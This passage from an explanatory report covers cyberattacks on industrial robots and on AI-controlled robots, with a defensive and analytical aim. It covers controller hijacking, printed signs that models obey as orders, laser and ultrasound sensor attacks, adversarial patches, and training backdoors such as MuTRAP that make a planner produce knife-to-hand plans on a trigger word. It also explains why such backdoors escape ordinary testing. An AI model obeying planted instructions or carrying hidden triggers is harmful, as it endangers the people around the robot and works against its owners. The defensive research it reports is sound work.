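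Factories put off updates because they fear lost production or new software faults, and robots stay in service for a long time, so some flaws remain open for years after a fix exists. Quarta and colleagues call this the "patching problem". They quote an executive of the robot maker FANUC, who put the cost of unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute in lost potential profit, and $2 million for a single incident. A planned update on a quiet Sunday should cost far less, but a manager who thinks an attack is unlikely may still postpone it. More than half of the 20 robotics experts who answered the researchers' survey did not consider such attacks realistic. The survey was small, and attitudes may have changed since.

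Universal Robots recommends that customers who can't update immediately put the robot behind a firewall, switch off the Dashboard Server, or allow only certain computers to connect. Switching off the server removes the intruder's way in, but some factories use it to run their robots. Allowing only certain computers to connect offers less protection, because an intruder may already control one of them.

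### Five kinds of unauthorised action

In their 2017 experiment, Quarta and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and Trend Micro, showed what an intruder could do after taking over a factory robot. They examined an ABB IRB 140, a caged, six-jointed arm that can carry 6 kg. The arm and its installation cost about $75,000. Its controller, a cabinet of computers, turns the robot's program into movements. Workers program and monitor the arm with a teach pendant, a handheld touchscreen with a joystick.

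The researchers found flaws that let them take over the controller through the network without a valid password. They demonstrated this on their own robot, and ABB fixed or mitigated all the flaws they reported. *Rogue Robots*, a companion white paper, praises ABB for promptly starting work on its response.

They identified five kinds of attack:

| Unauthorised action | People | Machine | Product | Evidence |
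|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the control settings | The arm may overshoot or press too hard | Instability and mechanical stress | Cuts or welds in the wrong place | Tested with one setting |
| Falsifying the calibration | The arm may move unexpectedly when it starts | Joints may go past their limits | Wrong positions | Files prepared, robot not started |
| Changing the program | The arm may move to where someone is working | Possible collisions | Small defects or hidden changes | Researchers loaded their own code |
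| Showing a false status | A worker may approach a live robot | No direct effect | No direct effect | Tested on the teach pendant |
| Changing the robot's actual state | The arm may start at full speed beside someone | Wear from repeated starts and stops | Spoiled parts | Inferred from another robot's software |

Calibration corrects for known errors in the sensors that measure each joint's position. If the calibration data is false, the controller can send a joint to the wrong place while the position readings look normal. Some controllers also protect workers by stopping the arm when they detect unexpected movement. An attacker could trigger this check repeatedly to keep the production line stopped.

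The researchers changed the text on the teach pendant so that it displayed "motors off" and manual mode while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. The false display is dangerous only when combined with another attack, because a worker who trusts the screen may lean over an arm that the attacker is about to start.

The researchers had no permission to run tests that might wreck the robot. They prepared settings intended to force the joints past their physical limits and showed them to the arm's usual technician, who agreed that the result would be destructive. That informed opinion is weaker evidence than the tests they carried out. The last row of the table is also less certain, because it concerns ABB's YuMi cobot, which the researchers did not have. They studied its software and found signs that an attacker could switch it from manual to automatic mode.

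### How a two-millimetre error could spoil a batch

The researchers' test of the control settings shows how an attacker could damage products without anyone noticing. The controller constantly compares each joint's position with where it should be, and corrects the difference. In the simplest case:

correction = gain × error

The gain determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If a movement needs a correction of 10 units, a controller with a gain of 10 produces it when the error is 1 unit, while one with a gain of 5 produces it only when the error reaches 2 units. The ABB controller also responds to how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing, so halving the gain does not simply double the error.

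Quarta and colleagues halved this gain for the robot's first joint and told the arm to move in a straight line. Its path differed from the normal one by less than 2 mm. They point out that an error this small can ruin a part in some jobs.

Suppose a robot welds a seam on one part every minute, and each weld must be within 1 mm of its intended position. An attacker alters the gain so that the welds are 1.8 mm off. An inspector measures the first part of each eight-hour shift. If the attacker makes the change just after that measurement, the robot produces 479 defective parts before the next inspection.

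A more patient attacker could change the program so that only one part in 50 is defective. Over two shifts, the robot makes 960 parts, of which about 19 are bad. If the inspector now measures five parts chosen at random each day, the chance of finding a bad one is:

1 − (49/50)⁵ ≈ 0.096, or about 10% a day

On average, the inspector would need about ten days to find the problem, by which time the robot would have made about 200 bad parts. The production and inspection figures are invented, but they show why a rare defect can be more expensive than an obvious one. The factory would also have to work out when the defects began, which is difficult if the attacker has deleted the controller's records.

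The gain attack probably threatens welding and milling more than drilling, because the arm welds and mills while it is moving, when the error is largest. A robot that stops before drilling a hole has time to settle into the right position. False calibration or a changed program could affect all three jobs.

A compromised robot can harm people who have never been near the factory. Quarta and colleagues warn that a slightly altered weld could weaken a car body and lead to deaths on the road. They also suggest that a company might damage a competitor's reputation by sabotaging its products. A factory can guard against both by measuring finished parts with an instrument that isn't connected to the robot, because an attacker who controls the robot cannot alter the measurements.

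### Protections that survive a compromised controller

The ABB arm had several protections that did not depend on its main computer. Wires connected the emergency stop and the dead-man switch to a safety board made mostly of relays and fixed circuits, which users could not reprogram. A worker has to hold down the dead-man switch while moving the arm manually. An attacker who controlled the main computer could not cancel an emergency stop by changing the robot's program.

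A worker could also check the robot's mode by looking at a key switch on the cabinet, which the false display did not affect. The cage also protected people who stayed outside it. A gate that cuts power to the motors through its own wiring would protect even a worker misled by the pendant.

Other protections were weaker:

- The controller read its speed limits and some brake settings from files, which an attacker could alter. A separate device that measures the arm's speed and cuts the power would be more reliable, provided the attacker could not reach it through the same network.
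- Some robots have an emergency stop that works through software or a wireless pendant. An attacker could block or misuse it, as with the Vision 60 walking robot.
- YuMi had no physical key for switching between manual and automatic mode. It is also a cobot, so workers have no cage to protect them if the mode changes.

Even a wired emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and pressing the button, and a fast arm may hit a person first. The stop also doesn't prevent a slightly misplaced weld, since the robot appears to be working normally. *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), an article from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, argues that such safety measures are no longer enough on their own because the robot is now a vulnerable computer "with more torque".

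### Attacks that stopped or damaged real plants

Attackers have caused physical effects at several industrial plants. The published accounts of these incidents do not describe a hijacked robot or an AI system in control of the affected equipment:

| Incident | Physical effect | Robot or AI system attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium | No |
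| German steel mill, 2014 | Staff could not shut down a blast furnace | None reported |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant shut down | No |
| Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A steam turbine and water treatment system stopped | None reported |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Flooding and loss of water pressure | None reported |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Four days offline | None reported |

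Stuxnet most closely resembles the covert attacks in the 2017 experiment. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed recorded readings from normal operation. It combined altered controls with a false status, and Quarta and colleagues later tested these two methods separately in a laboratory.

The Triton attackers targeted the plant's safety controllers, which are meant to shut it down before an accident. Their interference appears to have caused a fault that made the controllers trigger a shutdown. The attack injured nobody, but it could have removed the plant's protection against an explosion or a toxic leak. Even independent safety systems need to be isolated from attackers. A physical key on the controllers could have prevented the attackers from reprogramming them, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

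The Polish case is the best documented of the recent ones. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers first broke into a wind farm. From there, they used a private mobile network to reach a plant controller that still had its default password. They spent a week exploring the plant's network, then switched other controllers to stop mode and set passwords that kept the operators from restarting them. The steam turbine stopped, but the staff restored the plant quickly and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

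The company first blamed a contractor doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity team, suspected an attack because it knew of others that day. Staff had to reset the controllers to restart the plant, which also erased the controllers' records. The investigation took more than three months. Without the other attacks, the shutdown might still be considered a contractor's mistake.

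Those other attacks hit about 30 wind and solar sites and a larger heat and power plant. According to CERT Polska (2026), the renewable sites kept producing electricity and the plant kept supplying heat. The attackers also compromised a manufacturing company, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

In the United States, attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers at water utilities. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, reports that utilities in at least seven states had been affected by the end of July. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* gives a larger number, but a targeted system did not necessarily suffer physical effects. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that some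 utilities had to run equipment by hand for long periods or tell customers to boil their water. Officials quoted in press reports suspect Iranian hackers, but the FBI had not publicly named anyone responsible.

Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a CISA advisory that describes attackers altering programs on industrial controllers, falsifying operators' displays, and disabling alarms and automatic shutdowns. Criminals or foreign agents have therefore already used two of the five methods from the 2017 experiment (changing programs and falsifying status) on other industrial equipment. This makes similar attacks on robots more plausible, though robots use different controllers and software.

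The British case is less certain. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* relies on a report in The Telegraph, which blamed hackers linked to Iran. World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026) quotes the British energy department confirming an incident at a "small-scale energy generator". But SecurityBuzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* notes that nobody has said publicly whether the attackers stopped the plant or the staff shut it down as a precaution. The owner lost four days of production either way, but only a shutdown by the attackers would show that they could control the generator.

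### Why stoppage is more likely than covert sabotage

The Polish attackers stopped a turbine by switching off its controllers, so they did not need to know how to make it run badly without anyone noticing. Someone attacking a factory robot faces a similar choice, because halting an arm takes much less knowledge than making it produce faulty parts that pass inspection.

An attack can fail because the attackers lack this knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers seem to have wanted to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. But an error in the check for its intended target made the software delete itself, and the part meant to change the chlorine level only added text to a file. Only the component that copied the software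 to USB drives worked.

This protection may not last. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) notes a significant increase in published accounts of attacks meant to cause physical damage. It counts 163 industrial incidents that victims confirmed in that quarter, but this figure does not measure physical attacks.

Robots are also easier to practise on than a water treatment plant. In 2017 a used ABB IRB 140 arm with an outdated controller cost between $13,000 and $28,950. ABB offered a free simulator that shared most of its code with the real controller, and Quarta and colleagues learned most of what they needed from public documents. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on a popular arm at home. To make defects that pass inspection, the attacker would still need details that an employee or contractor might know: what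 the target factory makes, how precise each part has to be and when inspectors measure it.

To hurt a particular worker with a robot, an attacker would need to know when that person was within its reach, perhaps by watching through a camera. But an attacker who only wanted to stop production could injure somebody by accident, for example by restarting the robot while a technician was repairing it.

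### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

Factories now use AI to predict breakdowns, check product quality and advise operators. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly by nine government agencies from seven countries on 3 December 2025, covers the use of AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false information. It also lists injury, financial loss and reputational damage among the risks if an attacker manipulates an AI system.

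The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it applies equally well to a robot arm. It recommends that operators:

- Keep a person involved in any decision by an AI system that directly controls equipment.
- Set limits at which the equipment returns to ordinary automation or manual control.
- Send data out of the industrial network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in.
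- Check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or what workers can see and hear.

The third recommendation would protect best against an outside attacker. If an AI system that predicts breakdowns can only receive data, an attacker who compromises it may make it give bad advice but cannot use its connection to move the arm. This doesn't work for an AI system that controls the arm, since it has to send commands.

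Human supervision is less reliable because the supervisor may be looking at a false display. The independent sensors in the last recommendation help, as long as an attacker cannot falsify their readings through the same controller. A person also reacts too slowly to supervise every movement of a fast arm, so the speed limit and emergency stop have to work without waiting for approval. The agencies acknowledge that workers who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment manually.

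## Robots misled through their AI models

An outsider can make a robot act against its owner without stealing a password or breaking into a computer. If an AI model chooses the robot's movements, the outsider only needs to change what the model sees, hears or has learned. Researchers at Binghamton University asked a robot arm to serve an apple and added one made-up word to the request. The arm put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand. Its software was running normally, but the model's training had been tampered with. Researchers have tried this and similar attacks on real robots only in demonstrations on their own equipment.

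### How a model turns images and words into movement

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, describe how one works:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, often with one facing the table and another on the robot's wrist. If the owner speaks, speech recognition software converts the words to text.
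2. Encoders convert the images and the text into lists of numbers that a language model can process together.
3. The language model, usually a small one, combines these numbers and produces a code for the next action.
4. A decoder translates the code into a movement. It specifies how far to shift the hand in each direction, how far to turn it, and whether to open or close the gripper.

Other robots use a language model only as a planner. The model writes a list of steps in words, and separate software carries them out. A person or a program can read the plan before the robot moves, whereas a vision-language-action model may produce only numbers for the motors.

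Both designs share the weakness behind the Gemini calendar attack: the model has no reliable way to distinguish the owner's instructions from other information that reaches it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, classify attacks by what the attacker corrupts first. Three of their categories cover most attacks on the model itself:

- **Text or images in the scene.** The camera works properly and the model reads a sign correctly, but it treats the sign as an order.
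- **Sensor input.** The attacker distorts the picture or sound, so the model receives false information about its surroundings.
- **Training.** The attacker plants a backdoor, and the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears.

These attacks followed the robot "jailbreaks" of 2024, in which researchers reworded harmful requests until robots controlled by language models accepted them. Research from that period found that a robot's words and actions may not match, so a verbal refusal does not guarantee safe behaviour. In a jailbreak, the attacker gives the robot its instructions, whereas an attack using a sign, a laser or a backdoor can make the robot act against an owner who has asked for something harmless.

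### Signs that a robot treats as orders

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle with a camera at the front. They parked another vehicle in its path, so the correct command was to stop. Then they added a sign telling it to go ahead, either on the obstacle or beside it. The table shows how often each AI model wrongly chose to proceed:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
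|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o output a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then judged it safe to proceed because of the sign. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But better vision alone may not solve the problem. The signs worked more often on GPT-4o than on InternVL, and the researchers think one reason is that GPT-4o reads text better.

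The percentages count the models' commands in response to photographs from the vehicle's camera, not actual crashes. A separate test in a flight simulator tracked a drone's movements. The drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris, and without a sign it always chose the clear one. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof declaring it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

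A handwritten order is not enough, however. In a driving test with pedestrians crossing, a model ignored a plain sign telling it to proceed but obeyed the same word in different colours. The researchers used a program to search for effective wording, colours, sizes and positions. For the drone, poorly chosen words with an optimised appearance worked 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain black and white 25.5%, and the full method 72.8%. Signs made this way also worked about 71% of the time on pictures that the program had not used in its search. An attacker therefore needs access to the same model to practise on and some knowledge of the instructions its maker has given it, but anybody can carry the finished sign.

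UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) said the team would present the work at an IEEE conference on secure machine learning.

The security company VicOne staged a similar attack in 2026 at CYBERSEC, a conference in Taiwan. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a robot dog running a vision-language-action model that VicOne had trained. When the dog saw a picture of a boxer, it took up a fighting pose. When it saw a picture of a smiling woman, it traced the two halves of a heart with its front legs. A researcher then held a conference flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer had large, bold text about combat readiness and detecting hostility, and the dog switched from the heart to a punch.

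The demonstration shows that a printed page can change a robot's gesture, but it is weak evidence about robots on sale. VicOne chose the model, trained the punch into it and designed the flyer. The report doesn't give the number of attempts or mention a test with a blank flyer, which would have shown whether the words mattered or covering the picture was enough. VicOne also sells robot security, and in The Robot Report it promotes a product that uses simulation to test how manipulated images affect robots.

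VicOne's chief executive said in the same report that attacks on sensors have almost no entries in the CVE catalogue and that attacks on AI models are not properly tracked there either. Counts based on CVE entries are therefore a poor guide to how many robots a sign or a laser could mislead.

### Lasers, ultrasound and printed patterns

*Phantom Menace*, a peer-reviewed study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested attacks that distort what a robot's cameras and microphones record. Lu and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere, using a Franka Panda arm with two cameras and a microphone. They then attacked the sensors with lasers, projected images, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound.

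The ultrasound attack can disrupt a camera without anyone touching it. Some cameras use a motion sensor to help correct for shaking. Sound at the right frequency makes that sensor vibrate, so the camera corrects for movement that is not happening and blurs the picture.

The table gives the number of tasks each model completed out of 10:

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
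| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser that blinds the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Picture cut and wrongly joined by interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise that drowns out the instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False spoken order not to move | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

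Without an attack, the four models together completed 33 of 40 tasks, or 83%. Under the six camera attacks, they completed 12 of 240, or 5%. The failures included dropped objects, collisions, picking up the wrong object and erratic movement.

Ten trials per combination is few, but a fall from 10 to 0 is unlikely to be chance. The result may not apply to better-trained robots, though, because the researchers adapted the models to their laboratory with only an hour of recorded movements. They report that the real tests agreed closely with their simulations, which is true for some attacks and clearly wrong for others. In simulation, π0-fast completed at least 93% of the simpler pick-and-place tasks even when strong interference cut up the picture, but on the real arm it completed none. A maker that tested only in simulation would have thought this model was much safer than it was.

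In the last row of the table, π0 completed nine tasks despite the false order. A model that is little affected by late instructions may also ignore a genuine order to stop, such as when an owner sees the arm heading for a glass and shouts at it not to move. The experiment did not test genuine orders to stop.

Attackers can also disrupt the model with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed by a computer. The patch looks meaningless to people and contains no written instructions. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers placed an 18 cm square patch in a robot arm's workspace. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials for each condition. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an arm putting bread into a basket froze when a patch came into view, resumed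 when the researchers removed it, and froze again when they put it back.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that a misleading object lowered a robot's success rate by about 14 to 19 percentage points when one camera could see it, and by 31 to 40 points when three could. A patch stuck to a wall may therefore have little effect if the robot's arm usually blocks the cameras' view of it.

### MuTRAP: a backdoor in a robot's planner

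The toy-knife experiment comes from *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025). *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reported on it after the robotics conference IROS 2026. The robot was a UR5e, a collaborative robot arm from Universal Robots, mounted on a wheeled base, not a humanoid as that headline suggests.

MuTRAP attacks a language-model planner rather than a vision-language-action model. The planner combines a large, general language model, which runs on a central server and can serve many robots, with a soft prompt for each robot. A soft prompt is a small set of numbers adjusted in training for the robot's particular job. The robot sends its soft prompt with every request to steer the general model towards suitable plans.

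The attacker puts the backdoor in the soft prompt and leaves the general model unchanged. To do this, the attacker has to supply the training data or carry out the training, as a contractor might. An operator who checks only the model on the server will find nothing wrong.

Al Nahian and colleagues used 5,000 training examples of household tasks with suitable plans. They chose two made-up trigger words. For each word, they poisoned 10% of the examples (about 500) by adding the word to the request and replacing the plan with a harmful one. The harmful plan had three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

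They repeated this with seven language models and tested each with and without the trigger words:

| Model | Harmless plans without a trigger | Harmful steps produced, trigger 1 | Harmful steps produced, trigger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-R1-Llama-8B | 99.8% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| Deepseek-R1-Qwen-7B | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
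| GPT-J-6B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT2-Large | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The scores in the last two columns are the percentage of the three steps that the plans include. A plan that finds and grabs a knife but cuts no one still scores two thirds, although a robot would take the same two steps to slice a tomato. This makes little difference when the scores are so high. At the lowest score, 97.3%, between 2.7% and 8.1% of plans are incomplete, depending on whether each lacks all three steps or only one. At least 91.9% of the plans therefore include cutting the hand.

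One model can also contain several backdoors. In another test, one trigger produced the knife plan and the other produced a plan to put a cat on a stove and turn the stove on. Each worked 99.1% of the time. An attacker could sell the same compromised soft prompt to many customers and choose later which harm to trigger.

For the test on the real arm, Al Nahian and colleagues put toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table. A request to serve an apple, with a trigger word added, produced a six-step plan that began with the apple and ended with the hand, and the arm carried it out. They don't report how many times they tried this, so the near-100% figures apply only to written plans. The demonstration shows that ordinary robot software will carry out such a plan if nothing checks it, but a test with toys cannot establish their conclusion that the threat "can be fatal".

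Somebody also has to get the trigger word into a request. An owner is very unlikely to say a made-up word by accident, so the attacker would have to say it to the robot, persuade someone else to say it, or have access to the text the robot receives. The researchers assume the attacker has access to that text.

Backdoors in vision-language-action models can be triggered without words. In *TMT* (2026), researchers told a real robot to put a carrot in a pot. With an eggplant in view, it instead picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is the position of the robot's arm when it starts a task, and it worked over 90% of the time on five models. An ordinary vegetable or arm position looks less suspicious than a nonsense word, and could set off the backdoor when the attacker is absent.

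Attackers may also need less data than MuTRAP used. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the training examples made models carry out the attacker's chosen movement in 75% to 80% of trials. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) used only a few poisoned examples to plant a trigger word that disables a real robot. They warn that open-source robotics relies on trust in data contributed by the community. A hobbyist who downloads a free model usually can't tell who recorded the movements it learned from.

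### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A buyer normally tests a robot by giving it typical jobs and counting how many it completes. A good backdoor does not affect that count, so the test would not reveal it. Al Nahian and colleagues had five of their planners attempt six household tasks in a simulator, such as reading a book or turning on a light. With no trigger word, the compromised planners' average completion rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than those of the clean ones. Results for individual tasks varied widely in both directions, so the difference is probably noise.

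Searching for the trigger by trial and error is not practical either. Each MuTRAP trigger consists of two tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives:

32,000 × 32,000 ≈ 1 billion possible triggers

At one test per second, trying them all would take about 32 years.

A tester may not need the exact word, however. Al Nahian and colleagues also measured how often other words set off the backdoor by accident. When they planted ten triggers taken from earlier research or chosen at random, unrelated words produced harmful plans up to 71.6% of the time. Anyone who misspelled a request might have discovered the attack. The researchers' own method of choosing triggers reduced this to 2.5%, which they present as evidence of stealth. But suppose a tester adds a different nonsense word to each of 100 requests, and each has a 2.5%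 chance of setting off the backdoor. The chance of seeing at least one harmful plan is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

This test would cost almost nothing and would expose the backdoor about nine times in ten. The 2.5% figure comes from one small model with ten triggers, and a backdoor with a single trigger might be harder to set off by accident. Nonsense words would also never reveal a backdoor triggered by an eggplant. Still, buyers should test strange inputs as well as typical ones.

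A backdoor can also damage normal performance on a real robot. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm put strawberries in a bowl. A clean model succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, but a poisoned one succeeded in 17, even with no trigger present. A buyer who had both versions would notice the difference, but a buyer with only the poisoned one might blame the failures on the difficulty of the task.

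A backdoor can survive retraining the model on clean data, and one of the two attacks that Fu and colleagues studied is designed to do so. In simulation, the retrained model completed 93% to 98% of tasks without the trigger but still failed every task with it.

### What attack success rates leave out

Researchers usually summarise an attack with a success rate, but they define success differently. For MuTRAP, success means a harmful step in a written plan, and for the printed signs it means a wrong command in response to a photograph. Many studies of vision-language-action models count any failed task as a successful attack, even if the robot would have failed without the attack.

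In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, an unpoisoned OpenVLA model had an "attack success" rate of 32.3% because it failed about a third of its tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a rate of 23.5% with no attack and 39.5% with a harmless patch. Its attack patch scored 79.3% in the test closest to real use, in which the attacker could not see inside the model and the patch had to work as a physical object. The attack therefore added about 40 percentage points to the harmless patch's rate.

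Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much of the robot's normal success the trigger removes:

attack success = (success without trigger − success with trigger) ÷ success without trigger

But this measure can also be misleading. With the defence on and the trigger present, the arm completed 15 of 30 strawberry tasks. The poisoned model completed 17 without the trigger, so the attack success is (17 − 15) ÷ 17, or 12%. In a second task, with blocks, the arm completed 24 of 30 with the defence and the trigger, and 28 without the trigger, which gives 14%. The strawberry result looks better by this measure, although the arm failed half of the strawberry tasks and only a fifth of the block tasks.

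None of these rates measures the chance of injury. An arm that freezes has failed its task but hurt nobody. A knife attack can injure someone only if the trigger is present, a knife and a person are within reach, the robot can make the movement, and nothing stops it in time.

Suppose a kitchen robot has a backdoor like MuTRAP's, and a visitor says the trigger word at a random moment. The model produces the harmful plan 98% of the time. A knife is within reach 10% of the time, and when it is, somebody's hand is within reach 5% of the time. The robot completes the cut before a person or a safety device stops it in 20% of those cases. The chance of injury is:

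0.98 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If the visitor instead waits until a knife and a hand are both within reach, the chance of injury is 0.98 × 0.20, or about 1 in 5. These figures are invented, but they show how the same 98% success rate can come with injury risks that differ by a factor of 200, depending on whether the attacker can see the room and choose the moment.

A robot's body and control software can weaken an attack. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested patches designed to work on models the attacker has never seen. Patches are harder to use on real robots than in simulation because software that smooths a real robot's movements can partly compensate for a disturbed decision. Even with this smoothing, the patch made the robots fail every attempt in the tests.

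Independent limits on speed and force, like those on factory arms, can prevent a hard blow but not every injury. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water. The tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a speed limit would allow both.

An attack with a low success rate may still be a threat. If it works one time in 20 and failed attempts go unnoticed, the attacker can keep trying.

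### Defences and their cost in normal performance

Researchers have tested several defences for vision-language-action models, mostly in simulation:

| Defence | Attack | Result | Cost in normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on distorted images | Camera interference | From no improvement to a gain of 67 points | About 3 points for OpenVLA, up to 8 for π0 |
| Finding and painting over the trigger | Two visual backdoors | Attack success falls from 100% to 7.0% and 2.2% | Up to 1.2 points |
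| Compressing the image | The same backdoors | Attack success stays at 100% | Up to 5 points |
| Adding random noise to the image | The same backdoors | Attack success stays at 100% | Up to 9 points |
| Resetting some of the model's parameters | The same backdoors | Attack success falls to 99.9% and 60.1% | Up to 4 points |

Lu and colleagues tested training the models on a mix of distorted and normal images. This helped OpenVLA most against ultrasonic blur, raising its success rate on one set of tasks from 0% to 66.6%. It helped much less against projected images, and on long tasks OpenVLA's success rate fell slightly, from 14.0% to 11.8%. The researchers say the training reduced normal performance by about 3%. That matches their results for OpenVLA, but the average drop across all four models was only 1.4 percentage points. They did not repeat the test on the real arm.

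TrustVLA, the defence that Fu and colleagues developed, finds the trigger in the picture and paints over it. It monitors the model's internal uncertainty about each part of the picture, which a visual trigger makes unusually uniform. When TrustVLA detects this pattern, it covers small areas of the picture one at a time until the pattern returns to normal. It then fills in the responsible area to match its surroundings and passes the repaired picture to the model. If it can't find such an area, it reports a problem.

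In simulation, TrustVLA detected the trigger in 3,989 of 4,000 runs and raised no false alarms in another 4,000 without one. On the real arm with the trigger present, it raised the success rate from 1 in 30 to 15 in 30 for the strawberries and 24 in 30 for the blocks. This is a large improvement, but the arm still failed between a fifth and half of the time, which is too often for use in a kitchen. TrustVLA also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents its AI model over the internet may not have. It looks only for small visual triggers, so it does not protect against a spoken word or a starting position used as a trigger. Fu and colleagues do not claim that it would stop an attacker who knew how it worked and designed a trigger to avoid it.

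Defences against misleading signs are less developed. A robot could ignore all text, but then it could not read a warning label or follow a road worker's sign. It could accept instructions only from people it recognises, which Burbano and colleagues consider workable in a household but not on a public street. They argue that a robot must judge whether an instruction suits its situation. They tested none of these options.

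Al Nahian and colleagues did not test a defence against MuTRAP either, but they mention research on checking a robot's plan against safety rules before the robot moves. Such checks suit a planner because its plans are in words. A rule that the robot may cut only food would have stopped the attack on the toy hand. It would also stop the robot from cutting open a parcel, so the owner would have to approve exceptions. Rules about single steps would miss some harmful plans, since putting something on the stove and turning on the heat are both normal in a kitchen. To protect the cat, the checker would have to account for what is on the stove when the robot turns on the heat.

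## What a compromise costs the company behind the machine

A compromised robot can cost its maker or operator money even if it injures nobody. Some costs are direct, such as repairs, refunds, fines, legal fees and lost production. Others come from reputational harm. A loss can be counted as direct if it would remain even if everyone trusted the company as much as before.

A 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused mostly direct losses by this test. Clare and Coggeshall (2026), in *Discerning Cyber Risk*, put the company's direct costs at $220 million and cite an estimate of more than £1.9 billion for the total economic loss. The attack stopped production, so the company would have lost money even if it had kept every customer.

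### How lost trust reaches a company

A loss of trust can reach a company through several groups:

- Buyers may choose another brand or stop using the machine. This is hard to measure, because sales also depend on prices, advertising and competitors.
- Investors may sell their shares if they expect lower profits. A lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing new shares.
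- Insurers may charge more or ask harder questions. The D&O Diary, which covers insurance for company directors and officers, expects that lasting share-price losses could bring more investor lawsuits and closer scrutiny from insurers. The insurer At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) warns that customers' class actions can arrive long after a company has dealt with the attack itself.
- Business customers may cancel contracts. A factory can order a hundred robots at once, so losing one such customer may matter more than losing dozens of households.
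- Regulators may order a recall, demand years of security audits or close a market, as the United States did to new foreign-made robots.

These reactions can reinforce one another. A recall is a direct cost, but the announcement also tells buyers and investors about the flaw.

### Damage that passes between makers and operators

A flaw introduced by a machine's maker can damage the business that deployed it. Recorded Future describes a hypothetical munitions manufacturer that buys 100 humanoid robots to keep workers away from dangerous materials. Attackers within Bluetooth range send one robot into a restricted area, and others follow. The press finds out, the factory removes all its robots, production stops for weeks, and the manufacturer's government customer cancels its contracts. The manufacturer had chosen the robots and promised that they would make the work safer, although it did not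 write the faulty software.

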